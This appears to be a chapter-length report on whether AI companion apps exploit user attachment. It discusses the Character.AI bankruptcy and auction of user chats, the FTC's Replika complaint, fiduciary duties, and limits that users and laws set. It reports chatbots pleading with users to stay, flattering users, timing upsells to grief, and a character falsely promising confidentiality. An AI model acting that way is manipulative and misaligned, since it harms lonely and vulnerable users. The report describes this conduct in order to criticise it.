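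A company that wastes people's time also risks losing them to a good rival, because switching is easy. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, even though ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. Chai's tests fit this view, because avoiding replies that users disliked did more to bring them back than prolonging their chats.

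Competition only helps if people leave for something that serves them better. They may leave an assistant that disagrees with them for one that flatters them, and the "code orange" at OpenAI suggests that a company under pressure will worry if people like a safer chatbot less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to enjoy the chatbot less but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. A company that counted only how many people came back could not distinguish these participants from satisfied customers. Asking people again after a break from the product would help it make that distinction.

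## When earning from attachment is exploitation

A company can earn money from people's needs without exploiting them, as a dentist does by treating toothache. A lonely man who pays $20 a month for a chatbot to talk to in the evenings may be getting a bargain. The company exploits him only if it takes unfair advantage of his need. It is hard to say what makes an advantage unfair when the customer agreed to the deal and is glad of it.

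### Deals that both sides want

An English court faced this problem in 1903. The master of a tug had offered to help a ship in danger during a storm, on the terms "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed, and the tug saved the ship. Nobody had lied and both sides gained, but the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be consensual, good for both sides and still unfair. The deal left the captain better off than having no tug, but worse off than paying a fair price for one. For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special predicament. If three tugs had been nearby, no captain would have paid £1,000. The tenant who paid twenty times the normal price for a letter at midnight was in a similar position.

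The political philosopher Robert Goodin puts more weight on what people owe to those who are vulnerable to them. In *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987), Goodin describes exploitation as pressing an advantage when one ought to hold back. For example, driving a hard bargain is unfair when the other person is in no state to bargain, or has stopped looking out for their own interests, as friends and lovers do. A seller could therefore exploit a customer even at the normal price.

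Goodin's *Reasons for Welfare* (1988) gives four conditions that together leave a dependent person open to exploitation: the other side has much more power, the person needs what it supplies, the person can't get it elsewhere, and the other side can withhold it at will. A widower who talks to a companion app every night is arguably in this position, because no rival app has the character he talks to and the company can change the app's price or the character's personality whenever it likes. The company could therefore exploit him, though it may still treat him well.

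Wertheimer also discussed the puzzle of how rescuing the ship for £1,000 could be worse than letting it sink, if the tug's master was free to sail past. One possible answer is that the master wronged the captain even though he helped him. The puzzle matters for policy because a rule that makes a companion app's terms fairer helps its users, but a rule that closes the app may leave some of them worse off.

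### Two tests

Goodin's account suggests checking whether the person would accept these terms without the attachment (a **detachment test**). Wertheimer's suggests checking whether the terms would still hold if an equal alternative were easy to reach (an **alternatives test**).

The detachment test needs some care, since attachment is often a good reason to pay. Few people would spend £3,000 on surgery for a stranger's old dog, but a vet who charges the dog's owner that much isn't exploiting him. It is better to ask what the owner would have agreed to on the day he collected the puppy, if he had known all the terms. He would have agreed to pay for surgery, but not to let the vet double the bill because he was crying.

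The vet passes the alternatives test if a nearby practice charges about the same. But competition improves only the terms that customers notice and care about. Five of the six companion apps in the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues sometimes used manipulative replies to keep people from leaving, so a user who switched apps might have met the same tactic.

An ordinary therapist passes both tests, even though many patients become attached and all pay because they need help. A patient would accept the fee before the first session, and other therapists charge similar amounts. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists to end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it. A therapist fails both tests if she doubles her fee the week after a patient first describes being abused, knowing that he couldn't bear to tell the story again to somebody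 new. He wouldn't have agreed to that at the start, and he would leave if another therapist already knew what she knows.

### Paid intimacy, timed offers and private disclosures

Charging for a more intimate feature can be fair. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that Character.AI made most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls. Voice costs more to produce than text, users can see the price before they know any character well, and other companies sell voice too. Replika has made romantic relationships part of its paid subscription, which is also defensible if people know this when they choose the app.

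Memory is a harder case because it becomes more valuable as the user becomes attached. Suppose the widower's app stores his stories about his late wife for free for two years, and then the company starts charging $15 a month to keep them. Storing a few pages of notes costs almost nothing. The company could hardly charge $15 if he could move the character and its memories to a competing app in an afternoon, so the fee fails the alternatives test. It probably fails the detachment test too, because few people would agree at the start to pay whatever the company later decided to charge. The company could largely remove the unfairness by announcing the fee on the first day or by giving anyone who leaves a free copy of the memories.

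A company that times offers to emotional moments may still charge everyone the same price. On the anniversary of her son's death, a woman tells her companion app that she can't face the evening alone, and it offers her voice calls for $9.99. The offer passes the alternatives test, since a rival would charge about the same. The detachment test works better here, because she would probably have refused an app that announced it would make its offers when she was most upset. She might still be glad of the call, but the company could sell the same plan on a settings page, where she could find it on a calmer day.

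US regulators already treat grief as a reason for special rules on selling. Since 1984 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required funeral homes to give customers itemised price lists. Funeral homes still make money under this rule, but mourners can compare prices and decline what they don't want.

When companies use private disclosures for advertising, the user may pay nothing. Many people would agree in advance to see ads for boots after asking about hiking trails, but far fewer would agree to see ads for loans after telling an AI companion about a divorce. The alternatives test is hard to apply here because people rarely know how each company uses what they say.

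Attachment makes the problem worse when it leads people to disclose more. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI "therapist" said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A human therapist who said this would have a legal duty of confidentiality, but the character was imitating how therapists talk, and the company kept the chat.

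In a similar case involving human therapists, the FTC in 2023 required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million over allegations that it had promised to keep customers' health information private and then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. Because the case rested on broken promises, a company that discloses the practice somewhere in its terms could be harder to pursue, even if its customers would be just as unhappy to learn of it.

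### The Replika complaint and the FTC's inquiry

In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of designing the app to make people emotionally dependent and of deceptive marketing, including misleading claims about research and health benefits. They also alleged that Replika encouraged users to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

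If that allegation is true, the offers fail the detachment test for the same reason as the offer to the grieving mother. But advocacy groups wrote the complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on complaints from the public. Proof would require the company's records, because offers made at fixed intervals would sometimes fall in emotional moments by chance. The case would be much stronger if Replika's software chose those moments because people bought more then.

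The FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell their chatbots, and how they check for harm to children and teenagers.

The inquiry uses a power that lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it can't by itself lead to a fine. It can give the FTC evidence for later cases and end in a public report, though that may take years. A similar study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024. One of the seven chatbot companies was bankrupt less than half that long into this inquiry.

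### Why Character.AI ran out of money

North Carolina's attorney general said in November 2026 that Character.AI was reporting 12 million current users who averaged 120 minutes a day (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

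Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures, reported by 404 Media, from a declaration by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. Computing cost the company $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Over those eight months, staff cost another $2.5 million a month. The company cut its computing bill partly by adapting freely available models instead of building its own.

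Character.AI's monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million, less than its average monthly computing bill in 2026, the year with the lowest bills of the three. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, which at $9.99 each is about 280,000 subscribers. That is a small fraction of the more than 20 million monthly users that the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cited in a lawsuit against the company. Character.AI added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

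A rough calculation shows why long conversations didn't help. If all 12 million users chatted for two hours every day, they would spend 720 million hours a month on the platform:

computing: $7.0 million / 720 million hours ≈ 1.0 cent an hour

peak revenue: $5.3 million / 720 million hours ≈ 0.7 cents an hour

The real number of hours is probably lower, which would raise both results in the same proportion. Either way, an average hour cost more than it earned, even before counting wages and legal fees. Two hours of use a day per user is valuable to a company only if it can charge enough for it.

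Legal trouble added to the losses. Families had sued over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and the company settled several cases early in 2026. In 2025 it had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, so it presumably lost some of its keenest users. Koebler reports, however, that the company said in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The bankruptcy shows that attachment on a large scale isn't enough to make a companion app profitable, though one with a cheaper model or more paying users might make money.

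The losses also complicate any charge of exploitation. On average, Character.AI's users paid less than their chats cost, and investors covered the difference, so it is hard to argue that the company overcharged users as a group. But a company that loses money can still treat some customers unfairly. Price is also only one of the terms of a deal, and the bankruptcy drew attention to another, who gets to keep the conversations.

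### Selling the platform and its conversations

Character.ai told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million, but only for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, not for the app.

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they wanted from any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists child safety, age checks and privacy among their concerns. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that they feared a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's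 user data conditions*, reports that the company's standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions they set for a buyer. The court could still include protections in an order approving a sale.

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its app. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the firm had been registered one day earlier. The firm offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. The sale covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given some users.

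By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale. They also argued that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports their complaint that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog found it ambiguous, so the promise may be weaker in law than it sounds.

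On 4 November the court approved the rules for the auction, after the judge, Brendan Shannon, had indicated that he would overrule the states' objections. The court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to examine any sale of user data. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) presented the order as a win for the states, but the ombudsman advises the court and can't block a sale. On 24 November, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that the company name its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

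Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December 2026, the court had approved neither sale. It plans to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them around the end of the month.

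The company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. This answers part of the states' objection. Many users would rather see the platform change owners than lose a companion, and people often grieve when a service closes.

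But the exclusion may protect fewer young people than it seems. A child who gave a false age has an adult account. A user who confided in a character at 16 may now be 18, and the states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, whatever their age today. The continuity argument is also weak for people who have left. There are 21 million US accounts and only 12 million current users, so millions of accounts are probably dormant, and their owners gain nothing if a stranger acquires their old conversations.

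The transfer would fail the detachment test for many of these people, because few would have agreed, before they knew any character, that their chats could one day go to an unknown winner of an auction. The company could ask each adult whether to move their account to the new owner or delete it, and delete the accounts of those who never reply. That might lower the sale price and leave creditors with less, but the users didn't lend the company money and had no part in its losses.

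### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposes a more general remedy in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). The law treats doctors and lawyers as "fiduciaries", who must act in the interests of the people who trust them. Clients have to reveal private matters to them and can't easily check their work. Balkin argues that people are in a similar position with some digital companies, which should therefore owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

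A companion app fits this description better than most websites, since it invites confidences and often presents itself as a friend. A duty of loyalty would still let the company charge its users, as doctors charge their patients. It could sell voice calls at a posted price, but could not time the offer to exploit a user's grief. In later work Balkin argued that these obligations should "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data takes on the same duties. Under such a law, Smirks and Pangs would owe users whatever Character.AI had owed them, and the states wouldn't have to negotiate protections in the weeks before an auction.

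Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by keeping people online and targeting ads at them, its managers can't be loyal to both shareholders and users, and Khan and Pozen expected users to lose. They also worried that a flattering legal title would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as limiting the business model or breaking up dominant companies.

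Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders has never entitled it to break the law. If a statute bans disloyal treatment of users, directors must seek profit in other ways, just as they must obey pollution laws. This is a good answer where the statute names particular practices, but it is weaker where the law only tells a company to serve its users' interests, because managers under financial pressure will tend to interpret those interests in ways that suit the company. For example, they can sincerely believe that a lonely user is better off chatting for another hour.

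Bankruptcy sharpens the conflict. Character.AI told the court that it wanted "value-maximizing transactions for the benefit of its stakeholders", and a company in Chapter 11 must try to get a good price for its creditors. The auction raised the cash offer for the platform from $10 million to $24.7 million, but the extra money goes to the company's estate, not to the people whose conversations are part of the sale. A duty of loyalty would help those people only if it limited what the company could sell.

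## Keeping a distance and refusing requests

Character.AI's users had no say in who could bid for their old chats, but they had decided what to type, how long to stay and whether to pay for extras. Everyone who uses a chatbot or an agent makes the same decisions. A boundary is a limit a user sets on when, how or for what purpose they use an AI system.

### What makes a boundary reasonable

A reasonable boundary protects something the person values, is possible to keep, and gains them more than they give up. A trainee nurse who starts work at six in the morning might stop chatting at ten every night. She wants the sleep, she can check the clock to see whether she has kept to the limit, and she can have the same chat at eight instead.

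Many limits fail one of these conditions. A retired man who gives up his assistant because a newspaper article frightened him may be protecting nothing he cares about. "Use it less" is almost impossible to keep, because no single evening's use breaks it. A ban on help with letters would harm the man with dyslexia far more than it helped him. Stricter limits don't always protect more. If the nurse allowed herself ten minutes a day and abandoned the rule by Thursday, she would have done better with a limit of forty minutes.

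A user doesn't have to justify her limits to the company that makes an AI app. As a customer, she owes it only the agreed price and ordinary compliance with its terms, so she can decline to spend an evening on the app, talk about her divorce or give a reason for cancelling. Her employer may fairly require her to use a particular assistant at work, and a friend may fairly ask her not to type his secrets into one, but the app's maker has no such claim on her free time.

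### Guilt toward a chatbot that seems to have needs

Some users feel that they owe the chatbot something. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) found Replika users who felt that the app had needs and emotions they had to look after. This made their dependence look more like dependence on a person than like a gaming habit. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* (2026), by contrast, introduces chatbots as company that never asks anything of people, and many users probably like them for that reason.

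The study drew on nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Many praised the app for making them feel less alone, according to Scientific American. People who post about an app are not typical users, and most of the posts predate today's language models, so the study can't show how common the guilt is now. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) quotes a possible explanation for the guilt, which is that users are so preoccupied with being at the centre of a companion's attention that they may put its needs above their own.

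The guilt usually comes from a mistaken idea of what happens while the user is away. The model behind an ordinary chatbot runs when a message arrives and stops once it has produced the reply, so it isn't waiting for the user to return. A notification that a companion has missed someone was most likely sent on a schedule that the company set.

Monti et al. (2026) think Replika wrongs its users by inviting or demanding emotional attention that it can't return, and call this a subtle kind of dehumanisation. This criticism seems too strong for the invitations, because people happily give attention to novels and gardens, which can't return it either. It is more convincing for the demands, because a novel doesn't pressure the reader to keep reading.

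There is still a case for being courteous to AI. Immanuel Kant thought that a man who is cruel to animals becomes harder in his dealings with people, and Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, has made a similar argument about social robots. A child who hears her father insult an assistant all day may learn to make requests rudely. Some philosophers also think there is a realistic chance that AI systems already have interests of their own or soon will. In 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations because of that possibility.

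These are good reasons to be polite to an AI system, but a polite user can still turn down an offer or leave. Anthropic's measure lets the model end a conversation, so it doesn't support the idea that a user harms the model by leaving. Someone who feels bad about closing an app could say goodbye once and close it without waiting for a reply.

### Time and place, and what a phone experiment found

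A time limit restricts how long or at what hours someone uses an app, and a place limit keeps the app off one device or out of one room. Place limits are often easier to keep. Someone who takes her phone to bed has to keep deciding not to use the app until she falls asleep, but if she leaves the phone charging in the kitchen, she only has to decide once.

The best evidence on self-set time limits comes from research on phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used an app to record their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. *Digital Addiction* defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

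To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, about a third of the original reduction. In the next three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original reduction.

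To measure self-control, another random group was allowed to set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. Using the limits was optional and unpaid. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect hardly faded. By the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted their use. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that their use didn't already match their wishes.

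*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later account of the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems explained 48 minutes a day, or 31%, of participants' use. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because overuse one evening also strengthens the habit that leads to overuse the next. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and it varies widely between participants, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them to more than 100 for 13%.

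The people who could set limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they intended. Their general wellbeing rose by only 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance. The paid group's wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD, mostly through better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. A limit can therefore save someone time without making them noticeably happier.

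Limits on chatbots may work differently from limits on social media. People who block Instagram for the evening rarely need it for work that night, but people who block a general assistant may need it to finish a spreadsheet. They can also get round a limit on one chatbot by opening another. A lonely user who closes a companion app has an empty evening to fill, and the app may respond to a goodbye with a message asking the user to stay, which a social media feed doesn't do. Time limits also matter less for people whose problem is that they ask a chatbot to approve every text they send.

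Chatbots are in one respect easier to limit than social media, because a private chat with an AI includes no one else. People stay on social media partly because their friends are there and they risk missing out if they leave.

People who set limits on their own in a settings menu would probably also see worse results. The surveys in the experiment helped people set limits that matched the use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that limits would have been less effective without this guidance. The built-in tools on Apple and Android phones mostly let people override a limit at once. Some participants in the experiment could do that too, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or couldn't extend their limit at all. The wait is meant to give the temptation time to pass while still letting someone with a real need back in. The economists have not yet published a comparison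 of these versions.

### Cutting down without quitting

The American Psychiatric Association's *Need a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots?* (2026), by the psychiatrists John Torous and Nicole Benson, says people needn't quit altogether. It recommends replacing the habit with another activity, preferably one that changes how the body feels, such as a walk or a shower. It also advises people to track their sleep, stress or mood along with their screen time, treat a chatbot "like a tool, not a best friend", and ask for help early if they are struggling.

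This advice is sensible, but the main study behind it was about social media. It followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 for two weeks, then offered them a week's break. Symptoms of anxiety and depression fell among those who took it. Because participants chose whether to take the break, some of the improvement may be because those who did were ready for a change. Their time on social media fell by almost 90 minutes, but their total screen time hardly changed, so many had replaced social media with other uses of their phones.

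Torous and Benson also report that people who cut social media to 30 minutes a day did almost as well as those who stayed off it entirely. The same limit would have restricted nobody in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, where even the heaviest user averaged less than 30 minutes a day. People need to measure their own chatbot use first and set a limit below it. Guesses are unreliable, since participants in the phone experiment kept underestimating their future use, by about 4% on average, even just after a reminder of their recent use.

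### Topics and first drafts

A topic limit, which keeps some subjects out of the chat, suits people who use AI only briefly but bring it decisions they want to make themselves. The evidence for it is indirect. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices was far more common in talk about relationships than in software work. But people who have nobody else to ask about an embarrassing symptom or a violent husband would lose a lot by ruling those subjects out.

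With a narrower rule, a user may give up less of an assistant's help. A woman who is unhappy in her marriage could choose to ask an assistant how separation works and what a lawyer charges, but not whether she should leave.

For skills, the useful limit is often to try the task before asking for help, as the employee could do with her difficult emails. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, supports this approach. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI during practice but 17% worse in a later exam they took alone. Pupils who got hints mostly avoided the loss. The harm may be slower for an adult who has written emails for twenty years, because she would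 be losing a skill rather than failing to learn one, but both need to make the attempt. Trying first takes longer, and it isn't worth the extra time for a routine booking.

Asking a person first works in a similar way. Some participants in the ChatGPT break studied by Zhao and colleagues asked relatives for recipes and had a conversation as well. A person takes longer to reply than an AI system and may be wrong, so this rule suits questions where the contact itself is valuable.

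### A cooler persona, and features to switch off

Users can tell many chatbots to stop using endearments, claiming to have feelings and ending each reply with a question. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used cooler models felt less sad when their chats ended, although their health was no better. The change takes away some of the pleasure of chatting, and a user who feels low one night can reverse it with one sentence. Cheng and colleagues found that a cooler tone doesn't make flattery less persuasive, so users who want frank advice also have to ask for objections.

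The evidence for switching off memory is mixed. Memory did not make the model more engaging in the UK trial, but it can make a model more inclined to agree with the user, and the company may later use or sell what it stores. Without memory, a user has to repeat background information, such as her history with her sister, in each new conversation. This is tedious if she wants help with a long project, but it may be useful if she keeps returning to the same grievance.

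Users have less reason to give up voice. In Fang's trial, voice users were very slightly less lonely than text users, and a blind person or a driver may not be able to use text. If a voice keeps a user up at night, he can switch to text after nine.

Turning off notifications is the easiest limit to set, because it takes one decision and stops unrequested invitations to chat. In a two-week trial by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), people who received all their phone notifications in three batches a day felt less stressed and more in control, but those who received none became more anxious about what they were missing. A chatbot's notifications rarely carry news from another person, so there should be less to miss, though medication reminders are an obvious exception.

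### Refusing a plea, an offer, a question or a permission

Refusing a request is harder than changing a setting because the request comes during a conversation. Deciding on an answer beforehand helps.

Users don't need to answer a chatbot's plea to stay. They can close the app, and the only downside is briefly feeling rude. In the farewell experiments, most people who replied to such a plea only repeated that they were leaving, and each reply let the chatbot send another message.

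An upgrade can wait until the next day. If the woman who couldn't face the anniversary of her son's death still wants voice calls when she is calm the next morning, she can buy them. By waiting, she might miss a discount, or a call that would have comforted her that night. A rule with an exception for small one-off payments would avoid some of that loss.

When a chatbot asks for something personal, the user can check whether the task requires it. He has to share his income to get help with a budget, but not the name of his bank, and advice about a quarrel works just as well if he changes everyone's names. The answers may be slightly less tailored, but the company will have less of his personal information to pass on if it is sold.

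Access to accounts deserves the most care, because an agent can act in them as well as read them. The caterer who lets an agent run her business could start by giving it her calendar, add email once it has worked well for a month, and require her own approval for every payment. But approving forty flour orders a year is one of the chores she wanted the agent to take over, so a spending cap may be a better compromise. Refusing some permissions also makes it easier to switch to a rival later.

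### Break reminders

Companies could help users keep a distance by telling them when they have been chatting for a long time. In December 2024, Character.AI announced a notification that appears after an hour-long session, and OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT the following August. Users can dismiss these messages and keep chatting.

California and China now require reminders by law, though their rules differ in who gets them and when.

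| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours, a reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| California's SB 1119, as it stood in June 2026 | Children | By default, at most one hour per conversation and two hours a day |
| China's interim measures, in force since 15 July 2026 | All users of services that offer sustained emotional interaction | After every two hours of continuous use, a reminder to watch the time |

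The three-hour reminder in LegiScan's *CA SB243* applies to "companion chatbots", which California defines as systems that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, so a general assistant may count. The law does not require break reminders for adults.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law imposes time limits on minors and that OpenAI supported it. The limits in the table, which only a parent could change, come from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill. That version also barred chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks and gave companies until July 2027 to comply. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*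 (2026), the Assembly passed the bill on 31 August, so the signed law may differ in detail from the June version. The bill also amends the section that contains the three-hour reminder.

China softened a planned time reminder for users of AI companion apps before adopting it. Caixin Global's *China proposes limits on AI companion apps to curb addiction* (2025) reports that under the draft, companies would have had to tell users to take a break after two hours. Under the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies only have to remind users to pay attention to the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as being for users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text it applies to everyone. Users who show such signs must also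 get a prominent notice that an AI is producing the replies.

Another Chinese rule, Article 19, may matter more. It requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it to hold the user back by continuing the conversation. This seems to be an outright ban on pleas to stay, without the proof of significant harm that the EU's AI Act requires. Article 10 forbids companies to make dependence a goal of the service. The fines are small, at most about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 where a violation harms someone's life or health, though regulators can also order a service to stop operating. The rules exclude work assistants, question answering and education unless these involve sustained emotional interaction, so it is unclear whether they apply when someone confides in a general assistant.

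### Whether reminders work

The most relevant large test of such messages comes from gambling. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Mark Griffiths and Michael Auer studied a pop-up that appeared on a gambling site after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Of the players who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped playing. A fuller message, which told players how unusual such long sessions were and corrected common false beliefs about winning, roughly doubled this to 1.39%, but almost 99% still carried on. People who have played 1,000 games in a row may be unusually hard to persuade, and so may people who have chatted with an AI for three hours.

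Reminders that appear only after long sessions also miss most users. OpenAI found that fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for over three hours at a stretch, though they may be the ones who most need help. Someone who asks a chatbot about her boyfriend in thirty short visits a day would never see a reminder.

Some reminders could backfire. A user who has just described a panic attack may take "time for a break?" as a brush-off. A lonely man who already knows he is talking to software may feel worse if pop-ups keep reminding him. China's rules also let the service deliver the reminder in the dialogue, so an AI companion could tell a user to rest his eyes and promise a surprise for tomorrow. That would meet the requirement to mention the time while giving him a reason to return. A plain message from the app at a natural pause, not in the character's voice, would carry less risk.

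Hard limits don't depend on persuasion, but people can evade them. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (2023) and found no credible sign that heavy play had fallen. Their data mixed adults with children, so they could have missed a change among children. Even so, California shouldn't assume that a two-hour default will keep a determined fifteen-year-old to two hours, especially if he can enter a false age.

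### Who should carry the burden

Setting these limits is hard for users, who must notice a problem, find the settings and resist a product designed by paid specialists. When signing California's laws, Newsom said "Parents can't compete", referring to the engineering of social media. A lonely person using an AI system at midnight is no better able to resist. Allcott and colleagues note that limits work best for people who know they have a self-control problem and want to deal with it, which leaves out many of those at greatest risk.

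Companies can also use advice to individuals as an excuse. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2023), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that research on helping individuals behave better, including their own, has drawn attention away from changing the system's rules. Companies that oppose regulation have often promoted such help. If an app displays pleas to stay and also offers a timer, its maker can blame users who stay up too late for not using the timer.

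This is a strong argument against making personal limits the main policy, but a weak one against setting a limit. The nurse has to be at work by six tomorrow. California's July 2027 requirements come too late for that, and as an adult she wouldn't get the reminders anyway. Law can also take away things people value. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) mentions that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese services, had recently suspended their "AI agent features". A limit she sets herself affects only her, and she can drop it if it doesn't help.

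Companies and lawmakers can also make personal limits much easier to keep. On most devices and platforms, the tools are deep in settings menus and few people use them, but 89% of the participants in the phone experiment who were guided through setting limits did so. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly, or to start everyone with a limit that they can change or remove. A chatbot could ask users on the first day when they want to stop at night, then make them wait briefly before they can override their answer. The company would build the limit, but the user would still choose it. A company that offers such a limit should still be held responsible for a manipulative design.

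### A plan for one user

A hypothetical delivery driver, 41 and divorced, talks to a companion app in bed until about midnight. He also has a general assistant write every message he sends his ex-wife about their son. For one week he records his habits without changing them, and finds that he spends 150 minutes a day with the companion and sleeps six hours a night. He has stopped going to his Tuesday football game. He wants to sleep more, play football again and be able to talk to his ex-wife in his own words.

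His plan for the next four weeks is as follows:

- **Daily limit:** 45 minutes with the companion. A blocking app enforces it and makes him wait ten minutes for an extension.
- **Hours:** between 7 and 9.30 in the evening. The phone charges in the kitchen overnight, and he buys an alarm clock.
- **Topics:** his day, football and stories are fine. He writes to his ex-wife himself and may then ask the assistant whether anything sounds harsh. He doesn't ask either system who was to blame for the divorce.
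- **Requests:** he says goodbye once, waits a day before buying anything, and gives neither system access to his email or bank.
- **Replacement:** football on Tuesdays, and a call to his son on Thursdays and Sundays.

The 45-minute limit frees 105 minutes a day, or a little over 12 hours a week. He chose it over a complete ban because he enjoys the chats and thinks he can keep to it. After four weeks, he repeats the record and compares the two.

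| What he checks | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
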